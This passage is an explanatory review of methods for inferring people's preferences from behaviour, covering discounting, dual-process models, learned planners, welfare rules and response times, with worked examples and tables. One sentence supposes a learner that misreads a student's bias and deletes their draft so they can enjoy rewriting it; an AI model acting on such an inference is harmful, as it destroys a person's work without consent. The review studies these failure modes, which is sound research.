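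In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three lunches, and 54% inferred a preference for the cafe. Evans and colleagues give a 95% margin of 7 percentage points, but if each person answered once, the margin should be about 14, so the result is compatible with an even split. Still, people weren't simply counting visits, or nearly everyone would have said donuts. Agreement with human judges is also a limited test because people can misread one another. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority.

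### A correct model can leave the answer open

Suppose a learner somehow knows that the person in the gym example is a naive hyperbolic discounter with k = 1. Even then, two quite different people would behave identically:

| | Would-be exerciser | Card collector |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the membership | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1.5 |
| Enjoying the benefits | 30 | 1 |
| Going home | 0 | 0 |

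The would-be exerciser, as before, values the plan at 1 before buying the card and values exercising at −1 afterwards. The card collector has no plan to exercise but values owning the card at 1. After buying it, the collector values exercising at −1.5 + 1/2 = −1. Each choice has the same value to both, so they make it equally often even if they choose noisily. Without discounting, the exerciser's best plan is to exercise, for a total of 13, while the collector does best to buy the card and go home.

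Skalse and Abate characterise this ambiguity exactly. For a naive or sophisticated person with softmax choice, two reward functions produce the same behaviour when replacing one with the other changes the value of every available action in each situation by the same amount. A helper needs to know which person they are dealing with, because only one of them would welcome a reminder to go to the gym.

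A change of circumstances could tell them apart. If the gym closed but went on selling cards, only the collector would buy one. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a general version of this for consistent people whose choices include a standard kind of randomness. A learner can recover the reward function up to a constant if it observes behaviour under that same function in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors. The result assumes the learner already knows how the person's rewards lead to their choices.

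### Two reward functions and a cost of self-control

A hyperbolic discounter is still a single decision process whose rankings change over time. Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, models two processes directly, each with its own reward function and discount factor. The reflective process makes the final choice but incurs a penalty when it overrules the automatic one.

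The idea comes from economics, where Thaler and Shefrin's 1981 model has a far-sighted planner restrain a short-sighted doer by changing what the doer finds rewarding. In Gul and Pesendorfer's later model, temptation makes people worse off even when they resist it. Fudenberg and Levine described a long-run self that gives up some utility to control a series of short-run selves. In many such models, the impulsive side cares only about the present. Peysakhovich lets it look ahead too, and extends the approach to any Markov decision process.

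His simplest example is a dieter choosing between a donut and a kale smoothie. The automatic process values the donut at 1 and the kale at 0, while the reflective process values the donut at −1 and the kale at 1. Overruling the automatic process has a control cost, which is a number ψ multiplied by how much the automatic process loses:

value of an action = reflective reward − ψ × (best automatic reward − automatic reward of this action)

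The donut is worth −1, with no control cost because the automatic process selects it. The kale is worth 1 − ψ, so the dieter chooses it only if ψ is at most 2.

If the dieter chooses today what to eat tomorrow, each process applies its own discount factor, γ₁ for the automatic process and γ₂ for the reflective one. The kale is then worth γ₂ − ψγ₁ and the donut −γ₂, so the dieter chooses kale if ψ is at most 2γ₂/γ₁. With γ₁ = 0.6 and γ₂ = 0.99, this limit is 3.3. A dieter with ψ = 3 eats the donut when it is on the table but orders kale for tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting produces a similar preference reversal.

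The model also explains why people pay to remove temptations they could resist. Kale is worth 1 to the dieter when it is the only snack in the house. With ψ = 1.5, the dieter still chooses kale when donuts are available, but the control cost lowers its value to −0.5. The dieter would therefore pay up to 1.5 to keep donuts out of the house, for the same kind of reason that some of Bernheim and Rangel's addicts check into locked clinics.

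### Walking past a donut

Over a longer sequence of choices, the control cost depends on what the automatic process expects to happen next. In Peysakhovich's naive version, it expects to control every choice after the current one. Each step away from a donut therefore counts as giving one up, and the control cost is highest near the donut. With ψ = 5 and γ₁ = 0.6, the control cost of turning away is 3.2 when the donut is one step away, but 1.15 when it is three steps away. In the sophisticated version, the automatic process correctly expects the reflective process to refuse the donut anyway, so the control cost of moving away is lower.

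For the sophisticated version, the whole problem reduces to a simple objective. The reflective process chooses a policy π to maximise

V₂(π) − ψ × (V₁(best policy for the automatic process) − V₁(π))

where V₁ and V₂ are the total discounted rewards of the two processes. The first term inside the brackets doesn't depend on π, so the person acts as if maximising V₂ + ψV₁. (One printed formula in the paper, for the action values used in inference, omits ψ. The algorithm for planning includes it, so this is probably a slip.)

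Peysakhovich tested the model in a grid containing one donut and one kale smoothie, with ψ = 5 and the discount factors above. Starting from a corner, both kinds of simulated dieter walked around the donut to reach the kale. The dieter with the sophisticated automatic process passed exactly one step away from the donut, while the other kept well away from it. Dieters who started close to the donut ate it.

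He then generated 50 slightly noisy trajectories from each starting square and gave them to three learners, which also received the true discount factors. Averaged over 16 repetitions, they reached these conclusions:

| Learner's assumption | Dieter with a naive automatic process | Dieter with a sophisticated automatic process |
|---|---|---|
| One rational process | Likes donuts (wrong) | Likes donuts (wrong) |
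| Naive automatic process | Only the automatic process likes donuts (right) | Wrong, much like the rational learner |
| Sophisticated automatic process | Right order of preferences | Only the automatic process likes donuts (right) |

The rational learner had to assign donuts a positive value to explain why dieters ate a donut when they were next to one. If it then had to choose between giving a dieter a donut and giving them nothing, it would give them the donut, which the dieter's reflective process values at −1.

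The sophisticated assumption looks safer in this test because it got the order right for both dieters. But one small grid is weak evidence, and Peysakhovich considers the naive version more psychologically plausible. Fitting the models was also hard. Local search methods ended in very poor solutions, so he had to use a slower global search even though the environment had only two snacks.

### What separates the two reward functions?

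The learners in this test recovered two reward functions from one stream of behaviour, which seems like more than the behaviour should contain. The different discount factors make it possible. Suppose the two processes discount at the same rate γ. Then

V₂ + ψV₁ = sum over time of γᵗ × (r₂ + ψr₁)

where r₁ and r₂ are the automatic and reflective rewards at each step. This is the objective of an ordinary rational person with the single reward function r₂ + ψr₁. The naive version reduces to the same thing, because its extra control costs cancel out along any path. Behaviour can then reveal r₂ + ψr₁ at best, and nothing about how it divides.

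With ψ = 3, for example, the dieter's combined reward is 2 for the donut and 1 for the kale. Someone with no inner conflict who values donuts at 2 would behave identically, and so would someone whose reflective process values donuts at 5 and whose automatic process values them at −1.

When the two processes have different discount factors, delays help to separate their values. The donut's combined value is −1 + 3 × 1 = 2 if the dieter eats it now, and −0.99 + 3 × 0.6 = 0.81 if they eat it at the next step. If a learner can infer both numbers from noisy choices, and knows ψ and the discount factors, it can solve two equations for the donut's two unknown values, which are −1 for the reflective process and 1 for the automatic process.

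But the learner has to assume which process is the patient one. If it swaps the discount factors, giving the reflective process 0.6 and the automatic one 0.99, it would infer from the same numbers, 2 and 0.81, that the reflective process values the donut at 3 and the automatic process values it at −1/3. The same calculation for kale gives 0 and 1/3. The learner would conclude that, on reflection, this person wants to eat donuts and that an automatic habit of self-denial gets in the way.

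Both learners predict every choice equally well. The first description suits most dieters better, but the second might suit someone who has dieted so long that refusing food is automatic, and who regrets the dinners they missed. The behaviour does show that a patient process dislikes donuts and an impatient one likes them. Treating the patient process's preference as the person's real one is an assumption, which Peysakhovich makes openly when he takes the reflective reward as the standard of welfare.

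Delays are not the only possible way to separate the processes. Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, use changes in the menu. In their model, the reflective process decides with some fixed probability m and always picks the best option. Otherwise the automatic process decides, and it picks each option in proportion to a weight, which might reflect how familiar or eye-catching the option is:

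P(x from a menu) = (1 − m) × weight of x / total weight in the menu, plus m if x is the best option there

They prove that choices from menus of two and three options are enough to identify m, the weights and the reflective ranking. In one of their examples, m is 0.2, option x has a weight of 0.1, and three other options have weights of 0.3 each. The person chooses x 40% of the time from any pair and 31% of the time from the observed menus of three, less often than any alternative. Although x is the best option in the model, an observer who counts choices will conclude that it is the worst.

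The evidence is that the odds of choosing x over y rise from 0.67 (0.4 to 0.6) to 0.92 when z joins the menu. If people chose only in proportion to weights, as in softmax choice, adding z would leave these odds unchanged. They rise because the automatic process spreads its choices over more options, while x still gets all of the reflective process's 20%. An observer could test the model on a new menu of all four options, where it predicts that x will be the most popular choice, at 28% against 24% for each of the others.

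A successful prediction would support the formula but not the labels given to its parts. Masatlioglu and Vu point out that the formula also describes someone who follows a recommended ranking one time in five and otherwise chooses by weight. In that case, x is merely the top recommendation. The fixed ranking could also come from habit. If a smoker reaches for the usual brand one time in five without thinking, and deliberates erratically the rest of the time, the model would identify the habitual brand as the considered favourite. The theorem assumes that the reflective process is the consistent one, which is doubtful for anyone trying to quit.

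### Learning the biases from data

Each of these learners depends on someone having chosen the right kind of bias to model. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A learner that models only hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night and delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

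Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner, the mapping from a reward function to behaviour, including any biases. They used a neural network that takes a map and a set of rewards and produces a policy. The learner can adjust the network until its policies match a person's behaviour. It can also hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards until the policies match, which gives an estimate of what the person wanted.

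Fitting the planner and the rewards together fails without further assumptions, because a person who maximises a reward function behaves exactly like one who minimises its negative. Shah and colleagues assume that people plan in the same way across similar tasks, and add one of two further assumptions. In the first version, the learner is given the person's rewards for some tasks, so it can learn the planner from those tasks and apply it to the others. The second version uses no known rewards and relies on the assumption that the person is close to optimal. The learner first trains a network that models the planner to imitate an optimal one, then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

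They tested both versions on 12 kinds of simulated people, each providing 8,000 demonstrations in random grids. Six kinds followed their plans exactly, and the other six added softmax noise. The score is the share of the maximum reward that a machine would earn for the person by acting on the inferred rewards:

| Simulated person | Network assumes optimal choice | Network assumes softmax choice | Learned planner, some rewards known | Learned planner, near-optimal start | Exact optimal planner |
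|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 67% | 80% | 90% | 86% | 72% |
| Naive discounter | 86% | 74% | 91% | 88% | 96% |
| Naive discounter with noise | 53% | 77% | 99% | 76% | 48% |
| Sophisticated discounter | 88% | 77% | 92% | 88% | 97% |
| Sophisticated discounter with noise | 52% | 75% | 99% | 77% | 48% |

Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average. The version without known rewards needed to start from a near-optimal planner; without that start, its average score fell from 86% to about 3%.

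Shah and colleagues were nevertheless fairly pessimistic. They concluded that the loss from approximating planning with a neural network outweighs the gain from learning the biases. For a person who chooses perfectly, an exact planner earned 98% of the maximum reward, against about 87% for the learned planners. An exact planner also beat a learned one for the discounters without noise, even though it made the wrong assumption about them and the learned planner was flexible enough to model their bias.

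Their full results are more favourable to learning than that conclusion suggests. For noisy discounters, the exact planner earned 48%, while the planner learned from known rewards earned 99%. Averaged over all 12 kinds of people, the exact planner also earned much less than either learned planner. It did badly because it assumed almost no randomness, so the comparison is better evidence about noise than about impatience. An exact planner that allowed for both noise and impatience might have done best, which fits the authors' suggestion of an approach between fixed models and pure learning from data.

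Neither assumption is easy to satisfy for regretted actions. Learning a smoker's planner from tasks with known rewards requires knowing what the smoker wanted in those tasks. That is plausible for a maze or a game of chess, but the biases that appear there may have little to do with cravings. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. The known tasks would therefore have to include choices about cigarettes, but if the smoker's real preferences in those were already known, there would be little left to infer. Near-optimal choice is also a poor assumption for someone who gives in on 90 occasions out of 100.

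Later work has made progress on half of the problem. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* takes the driver's reward function as known and infers only what the driver tends to overlook. In a first test on 1,000 simulated drivers in a simple grid, its learner estimated attentional biases about ice and traffic cones well, but those about parked cars less well. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that drivers in the model attend to parked cars almost regardless of their bias, so the bias has little effect on their driving.

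The method also worked on simulated drivers in traffic scenes recorded from real roads, using the equivalent of 12 minutes of driving per driver. The study did not infer rewards and biases jointly or test the method on human drivers, leaving both to future work.

### People who are still learning

All these learners assume that the person's way of choosing stays the same throughout the observation period. Abdel Sadek and colleagues drop this assumption. Their guarantee for copying the person's last action extends to sequential problems if the learner stores the last action taken in each situation.

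That guarantee assumes only that the person's average performance loss shrinks towards zero, which isn't enough to recover the strengths of their preferences. Suppose someone always orders the same dish. They may love it and dislike the rest of the menu, or they may value every dish equally. Their performance loss is zero in both cases, and more observation can't distinguish the cases, so any estimate must stay wrong by a fixed amount in at least one of them.

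The learner can learn more if the person's choices are noisy in a known way. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider people who choose by the softmax rule, using estimates of each option's value that approach the truth over time. The learner can calculate how often the person chose each option over their whole history and infer relative values from the logarithms of these frequencies. For example, suppose a viewer picks thrillers over comedies half the time for the first 100 evenings and three times in four after that. With a reliability parameter of 1, the true difference in value is log(0.75/0.25), or 1.10. The learner's estimate would be 0 after 100 evenings, about 0.97 after 1,000 and 1.09 after 10,000, as the early exploration becomes a smaller share of the record.

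They prove that the average error of this method shrinks if the viewer's errors also shrink and the viewer keeps trying every option often enough. They conjecture that similar guarantees hold for two other measures of success, including how good the inferred best action is. They also note that exact softmax choice is a poor model of human limitations, because it requires a perfect estimate of every option's value.

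Bias can permanently stop a person from learning which option is best. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study users who try several options repeatedly but misperceive the results. Under confirmation bias, the more confident users are that an option is good, the more likely they are to dismiss a bad result. Biechy and colleagues prove that such a user has a positive probability of settling permanently on an inferior option. In one simulation, the biased users' performance loss after 1,000 rounds was 17 times that of unbiased users. Because the biased users' average loss never shrinks to zero, the guarantee for copying doesn't apply, and a machine that copied them would stay on the inferior option too.

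A learner that sees only actions may be unable to detect that a user is biased. Suppose a restaurant serves a good meal 40% of the time, and a diner remembers half of the bad meals as good. The diner then remembers 40% + 30% = 70% of the meals as good, and visits in the same pattern as an unbiased diner whose restaurant really is good 70% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method can tell these two diners apart better than guessing. This kind of bias is fairly harmless, because a diner who misremembers every restaurant in the same way will still rank them correctly. The proof doesn't cover confirmation bias, and whether passive observation could reveal that bias is an open question.

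Changing the outcomes of a user's choices can reveal confirmation bias. If an option starts to fail every time, unbiased users soon abandon it, while biased users dismiss the failures and keep choosing it. In simulations, Biechy and colleagues needed 16 rounds to separate the two groups well when they forced users to keep choosing the failing option, and 27 rounds when users chose freely. They consider even 16 failures in a row far too disruptive for real people, who would probably give up on the system first. They also argue that developers should never fabricate outcomes, and recommend showing consenting users genuine counter-evidence when little is at stake.

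## Can an observer tell which choices were automatic and set them aside?

An observer could identify the automatic choices, ignore them, and infer preferences from the rest. The learners built by Peysakhovich and by Shah and colleagues are instead designed to explain every action, including the regretted ones. Cerigioni's *Dual Decision Processes* (2019; journal version 2021) shows how to set aside one kind of automatic choice, in which people repeat what they did before.

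One of his examples is a supermarket shopper. On the first visit, the shopper compares the products and buys the ones they like best. If prices and shelves look much the same next time, the shopper buys the same things without thinking. Suppose a new product then appears and the shopper sticks with the old one. The purchase looks the same whether they prefer the old product or never considered the new one.

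### When people repeat themselves

In Cerigioni's model, the automatic process rates how similar the present situation is to each past one, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the similarity to a past situation exceeds the person's threshold, and the option they chose then is available now, they choose it again. If several past choices qualify, the model doesn't specify which one they repeat. If none qualifies, the reflective process picks the best available option. People who find thinking effortful have a low threshold, so they repeat past choices more often.

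His worked example has ten options, which could be dishes in a canteen, numbered from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The similarity of two menus is the number of dishes they share divided by the number of different dishes across both. The threshold is 0.55. The table shows eight days and, for each, the earlier days that matter.

| Day | Menu | Choice | Most similar day whose choice is available | Most similar day with the same choice | Process |
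|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3 | none | none | Reflective |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3 | day 1 (0.67) | day 1 (0.67) | Automatic |
| 3 | 1, 3, 4, 7 | 1 | day 2 (0.43) | none | Reflective |
| 4 | 2, 4, 7 | 2 | none | none | Reflective |
| 5 | 1, 3, 6 | 1 | day 2 (0.50) | day 3 (0.40) | Reflective |
| 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | day 2 (0.67) | day 3 (0.60) | Automatic |
| 7 | 2, 4, 8 | 2 | day 4 (0.50) | day 4 (0.50) | Reflective |
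| 8 | 2, 4, 8, 9, 10 | 2 | day 7 (0.60) | day 7 (0.60) | Automatic |

On day 2, the menu shares four of six dishes with day 1, so the person orders dish 3 again, even though dishes 1 and 2 are now available. On day 3, no earlier menu is similar enough, so the person thinks about it and picks dish 1. On day 6, the person could repeat either dish 3 from day 2 or dish 1 from day 3, and happens to repeat dish 1.

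Of the three automatic choices, only the one on day 2 is a mistake. On days 6 and 8, the person would have ordered the same dish after thinking about it.

### Working backwards from the choices

Suppose an observer sees the menus and the choices, and knows how similar the menus are, but doesn't know the person's preferences or threshold. An observer who assumes every choice reveals a preference reaches a contradiction, because the person chose dish 3 over dish 1 on day 2 and dish 1 over dish 3 on day 3.

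Cerigioni's algorithm starts with first-time choices, which must be deliberate because the person had no earlier choice of that dish to repeat. The choices on days 1, 3 and 4 were first-time choices. On day 3, the person could have repeated dish 3 from a menu with a similarity of 0.43 but didn't, so the similarity threshold is at least 0.43.

This shows that day 5 was deliberate too, because the person could have copied dish 1 only from day 3, at a similarity of 0.40, which is too low. Dish 3 was also on the menu that day, and the person could have copied it from day 2 at 0.50. Since they deliberated instead, the threshold is at least 0.50. On day 7, they could have copied dish 2 only from day 4, at exactly 0.50, so day 7 was deliberate as well.

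The algorithm identifies automatic choices by finding contradictions between choices. If the person's preferences are consistent, at least one of the choices on days 2 and 3 must have been automatic. If a similarity of 0.43 was enough to make the person repeat themselves on day 3, then 0.67 was enough on day 2, so the day 2 choice must have been automatic in either case. Likewise, in a longer cycle, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, the choice in the most familiar situation must be automatic.

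The threshold is therefore below 0.67, so the choice on day 6 was automatic too. The person must have copied dish 1 from day 3, at a similarity of 0.60, so the threshold is below 0.60. Day 8 also reached 0.60, so that choice was automatic as well.

The algorithm has now labelled all eight days correctly and found that the threshold is at least 0.50 and below 0.60. The five deliberate choices show that the person prefers dish 1 to dishes 3–7, dish 2 to dishes 4, 7 and 8, and dish 3 to dishes 4, 5 and 6. Cerigioni also lists dish 1 as better than dish 2. This seems to be a slip, because the two dishes were available together only on days 2 and 6, when the person chose automatically. With other records, the algorithm may leave some choices unlabelled.

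### What the algorithm assumes

An observer can check whether the model fits by testing that the choices the algorithm traces back to first-time choices never contradict one another. Cerigioni calls this condition Link-Consistency and proves that a record satisfies it if and only if some preferences and some threshold could have produced the record.

An ordinary wish for variety is enough to violate this condition and refute the model. Suppose someone orders soup when salad is available, and the next day orders salad when soup is available. Both are first-time choices, so the model counts both as deliberate, and they contradict each other however similar the two days were.

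The way firms set prices gives the model some indirect support. Cerigioni cites research finding that, in about two thirds of markets, firms raise prices when their costs rise but tend not to lower them when costs fall. He argues that a price rise makes the old purchase unaffordable, so shoppers have to think again, whereas after a small price cut many shoppers repeat their last purchase, so the firm gains few customers. Other economists attribute the same pattern to the effort of searching for better prices.

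The main assumption is that the observer knows how similar the person finds different situations. Cerigioni argues that people in the same culture largely agree on this. Most would say that an Italian restaurant is more like a French one than a Chinese one, even if they differ in how alike two restaurants must be before they choose automatically. He also shows that a version of the algorithm works when the observer knows only some of these comparisons, such as that a shop feels more familiar after a small change to one price than after a large change to every price.

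Researchers could also estimate similarity from a large group of people. Suppose 30% of customers would choose a product if they thought about it. If 50% of its previous buyers still choose it after one change to the shop, and 35% after another, the first change seems to have left the shop more familiar. This method requires knowing what customers would choose on reflection, at least for the group as a whole, and which features people compare. If canteen customers respond to the length of the queue and not to the menu, the algorithm could label their choices wrongly.

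### Outdated habits and temptations

In this model, every automatic choice copies an earlier one, and the chain of copies always begins with a deliberate choice. Mistakes happen because the options change and the person doesn't notice. For example, a canteen that replaces one of its four dishes each day has a similarity of 0.6 from one day to the next. If it always keeps dish 3, someone with a threshold of 0.55 who ordered dish 3 on the first day could keep ordering it indefinitely, even though every other dish will have been replaced after three days.

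Cerigioni contrasts his model with models of temptation, in which a short-run self and a long-run self want different things. In his model, familiarity determines which process acts, whether or not the reward is immediate.

The algorithm therefore gives a strange answer for a smoker. Suppose the record begins with the smoker's first cigarette, at the age of fifteen, and they go on to smoke whenever they get the chance. The first cigarette counts as deliberate, so the algorithm infers that they prefer smoking to not smoking. No later choice contradicts this, so it never labels any cigarette as automatic. If the smoker had refused a cigarette before accepting one, the refusal and the acceptance would both be first-time choices, and the model would be rejected.

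### Relying only on choices that never conflict

An observer who doesn't know why a person's choices conflict could rely only on the comparisons on which those choices agree. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose counting x as better than y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, across all situations that the observer treats as relevant to the person's welfare. A situation includes the available options and the conditions of the choice, such as its timing, the order of the options or which one is the default.

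They prove that this rule never ranks options in a circle, even when the person's choices do, and that no other rule can rank more pairs without sometimes overruling a choice the person made. The rule can't rank dishes 1 and 3 in the eight lunches, because the person chose each when the other was available. Cerigioni can rank them because his algorithm gives a reason to ignore day 2.

The same thing happens with the dieter who orders kale for tomorrow but eats a donut when one is on the table. The dieter sometimes chooses each snack over the other, so neither counts as better. The rule still ranks both above a stale sandwich if the dieter never picks the sandwich when either snack is available.

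To rank the kale and the donut, the observer has to exclude one of the two situations. Bernheim and Rangel describe an argument for trusting each choice. The choice made in advance may be the better guide because temptation is far away, or the choice at the table may be the better guide because people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy".

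Bernheim and Rangel suggest using other evidence to exclude choices made when the person misunderstood the options. Suppose someone picks x when they hear the options described, but y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark, they probably couldn't read the written part, so the first choice is the better guide. American visitors to Britain sometimes step into traffic because they look the wrong way, which doesn't show that they want to be hit. Bernheim and Rangel would also exclude addicts' choices made near drug cues, since in their account the cues distort the brain's forecast of the reward.

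To apply this rule to the dieter, the observer must find out whether the dieter remembers their diabetes when choosing. If they forget it whenever they see a donut, the observer can exclude that choice, and the kale counts as better. If they remember it and want the donut anyway, there is no misunderstanding to correct, and the rule doesn't determine which food is better. Ferreira, in *Which choices merit deference*, meets a similar problem with a choice of snacks, and notes that an observer who trusts only reasoned choices needs evidence of how each choice came about.

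Counting choices doesn't resolve the conflict either. If the dieter would order kale on any of the 30 days before the snack, kale is the choice at 30 of the 31 points in time. But people rarely order snacks a month ahead, so the dieter may pick the donut in most of the choices they actually face. Bernheim and Rangel mention both ways of counting and see no general reason to prefer one.

### Correcting for a known distortion

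Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, object that this cautious rule ranks few options, and fewer as the observer collects more data, because one odd choice can remove a ranking but never add one. They propose assuming that the person has stable preferences and that a specific process distorts them. The observer then looks for the preferences that would produce all the observed choices when distorted by that process.

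In their first example, a person chooses among a, b and c, always considering them in alphabetical order. On Mondays, the person picks c if it is available and otherwise a. On Fridays, they pick a if it is available and otherwise c. Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks both a and c above b but can't rank them against each other.

But suppose the person takes the first option that is good enough, or the best available one if none is good enough. On Mondays they pass over a to reach c, so a isn't good enough that day and c must be better than a. On Fridays their standards are lower, so they stop at a. The only ranking that fits both days is c, then a, then b.

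The observer can test such an assumption to some extent. Suppose the person can't go back, and so takes the last option when none is good enough. Choosing c from all three on a Monday would then mean that neither a nor b was good enough. The person should therefore take b, the last option, when offered only a and b, but they choose a. The data rule out this version of the assumption, although several other explanations may still fit.

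An assumed process can also reverse a preference on which all the person's answers agree. In another of their examples, a person ranks four options once as c, b, a, d and once as d, b, a, c. Both rankings put b above a. Suppose that whenever the person reverses two options, they also reverse everything in between. The true ranking must then be either c, a, b, d or d, a, b, c, and both put a above b. If it is the first, the person swapped a and b on one occasion and reversed the whole ranking on the other. An observer would want strong evidence for that process before telling the person that both answers were wrong.

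Rubinstein and Salant consider a more plausible distortion, in which a shop places certain products near the cashier, which can only make them more attractive. If a customer buys an apple instead of the chocolate at the till, an observer can infer that they prefer the apple, but if they buy the chocolate, the observer can't tell which they prefer.

A similar assumption about smoking would be that cravings can only make smoking more attractive. For the person who smoked on 90 of 100 occasions, the ten abstentions would then be good evidence of a wish to abstain, and the 90 cigarettes would not be evidence of any preference. Under a softmax choice model, the same record would indicate a preference for smoking. Rubinstein and Salant's framework ignores how often the person makes each choice, so one abstention would count for as much as ten. Someone who likes smoking but abstained once because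 of a sore throat would then look like someone who wants to quit. Rubinstein and Salant point out that their framework could include probabilities, but the observer would then have to know how likely each distortion is.

### How long a choice takes

Response times might help show how a choice was made. In *Instinctive and Cognitive Reasoning*, Rubinstein recorded the response times of several thousand answers to decision problems and games, and suggested that instinctive choices take less time than reasoned ones. But a fast choice may also come from a clear preference, as in the evidence-accumulation model. People take longer to choose when two options are close in value, a robust finding in psychology.

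This relationship makes response times useful for measuring preferences. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, first show that a person can choose x more often than y while valuing y more on average. Suppose the person's valuations fluctuate from day to day. On 70 days out of 100, they prefer x by 1, and on the other 30 they prefer y by 4. They choose x on 70% of the days, but on average they value y by 0.5 more than x.

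Response times can reveal this, because the person should choose x slowly and y quickly. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the person values x more on average, or at least as much, if

share of all choices that are x and take at most t ≥ share of all choices that are y and take at most t

for every time t. In other words, x must be ahead however short a time limit the observer sets. In the example, y is ahead among the fastest choices, so the observer can't conclude that the person prefers x. The proof requires no assumption about the shape of the random fluctuations, except that they average out to zero. If the fluctuations are symmetric, as in softmax choice, the preferred option always passes this test.

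If fluctuations are symmetric, response times can rank options the person has never chosen between. Someone who slowly picks tea over juice but quickly picks tea over cola probably likes juice more than cola, because the slow choice suggests that juice is close to tea in value.

The newest work applies these ideas to the comparisons that developers use to train language models. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, consider a large group of anonymous people who each make one choice. They assume that each person accumulates evidence until it reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1, and 70% of people mildly prefer answer A, by 0.5, while 30% strongly prefer answer B, by 2. People then choose A about 52% of the time, although they prefer B by 0.25 on average.

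No amount of data on choices alone would fix this. Echenique and colleagues weight each choice according to its response time, and prove that the weighted average approaches the true average preference as more people take part. In their tests, which included a real dataset of choices between earlier and later rewards, the method did about as well as one given the threshold in advance, while an estimate based only on choices stayed biased. The method assumes that everyone has the same threshold, so a naturally careful person could be mistaken for someone with a weak preference. Standard datasets for training language models don't yet include response times, though collecting them would be cheap.

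Other studies report gains from using response times. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) finds that a model can't generally adapt to people with unfamiliar preferences from their choices alone, but can when it also receives response times. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses response times to learn rewards from fewer comparisons.

These methods measure how strongly a person is pulled towards an option, and that pull could come from a craving. Suppose the would-be quitter lights up within a second on 90 occasions and takes five seconds to resist on the other ten. Within any time limit, the person has chosen smoking at least as often as abstaining, so by this test they value smoking at least as much. The test relies on departures from the person's real preference averaging out to zero, but a craving always pushes in the same direction.

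### Looking for two processes

Researchers can detect a second process by comparing decisions where it should help with decisions where it should interfere. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Garagnani (2025), in *Noise and Bias*, model a reflective process that makes more errors when options are close in value, and a faster, more consistent automatic process that certain cues trigger. The processes are in alignment when they favour the same option and in conflict when they favour different ones. A choice counts as an error if it differs from what the reflective process favours.

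Suppose the reflective process picks its favoured option 80% of the time and takes three seconds, while the automatic process does so 95% of the time and takes one second. If the automatic process decides on 30% of occasions, the results are as follows:

| | Correct choices | Average time when correct | Average time for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 84.5% | 2.3 seconds | 2.8 seconds |
| Conflict | 57.5% | 2.9 seconds | 1.7 seconds |

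When the automatic and reflective processes tend to select different options, errors are faster than correct choices because most errors come from the automatic process. When both tend to select the same option, errors are slower than correct choices because most come from the reflective process. A single process with random errors wouldn't be expected to produce this reversal.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tested the prediction on 166 people in Zurich, who each made 300 guesses about which of two urns a sample of four balls came from. Before seeing the sample, participants learned how likely each urn was. Suppose the left urn has a two-thirds chance of being the source. Two thirds of its balls are black, compared with one third of the right urn's. If the sample contains one black ball and three white ones, the right urn is now twice as likely as the left. Someone who ignores the sample will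 still say left, so the two processes conflict.

The response times showed the predicted pattern in this experiment and in a second one on choices between lotteries. Recordings of electrical activity in the brain give more direct evidence that ignoring the sample can be automatic. In an earlier study by Achtziger and others, which Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite, people who often made this error began preparing their answer before the sample appeared.

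This is good evidence that two processes were at work, but it doesn't show which one produced a particular guess. In the calculation above, a third of the errors in conflict come from the reflective process, and in practice the two processes' response times overlap. An observer could estimate how often the automatic process decides, but couldn't reliably pick out its choices and set them aside.

The experimenters also had a way to tell which choices were errors. Probability theory gives the correct answer about the urns, and for the lotteries they estimated each person's preferences from a separate set of choices. An observer of smokers has no such way to identify errors. The model predicts that someone who wants to quit but has a smoking habit will decide quickly when they smoke and slowly when they abstain, because their errors are fast. It predicts the same pattern for someone who wants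 to smoke and has the habit, but their errors are the rare, slow decisions to abstain.

The two smokers should behave differently when nothing triggers the habit. In the model, the reflective process then acts alone, so the would-be quitter mostly abstains and the enthusiast mostly smokes. An observer might tell them apart by watching them during a flight stopover, away from their morning coffee and usual bar. But the observer would have to assume that no other automatic process, such as a dislike of smoking in front of strangers, was affecting their choices there.

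## Can behaviour alone show which process carries the person's values?

Like the flight-stopover test, every attempt to infer a person's preferences from behaviour needs an assumption about what drives their choices. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that this is true even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every possible situation.

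### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function and a planner, which maps rewards to behaviour. Shah and colleagues tried to learn this mapping. The observer sees only the resulting policy and tries to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

Take a person who smokes after coffee and abstains on stopovers, and suppose these are the only two situations. At least four pairs produce this policy:

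| Reward function | Planner | Description of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for abstaining, 0 for smoking | Takes the better action, except after coffee, when it smokes | Wants to quit but has cravings |
| 0 for everything | Ignores the rewards and carries out the policy | Wants nothing |
| 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for the alternative | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Always does what they want |
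| −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for the alternative | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Never does what they want |

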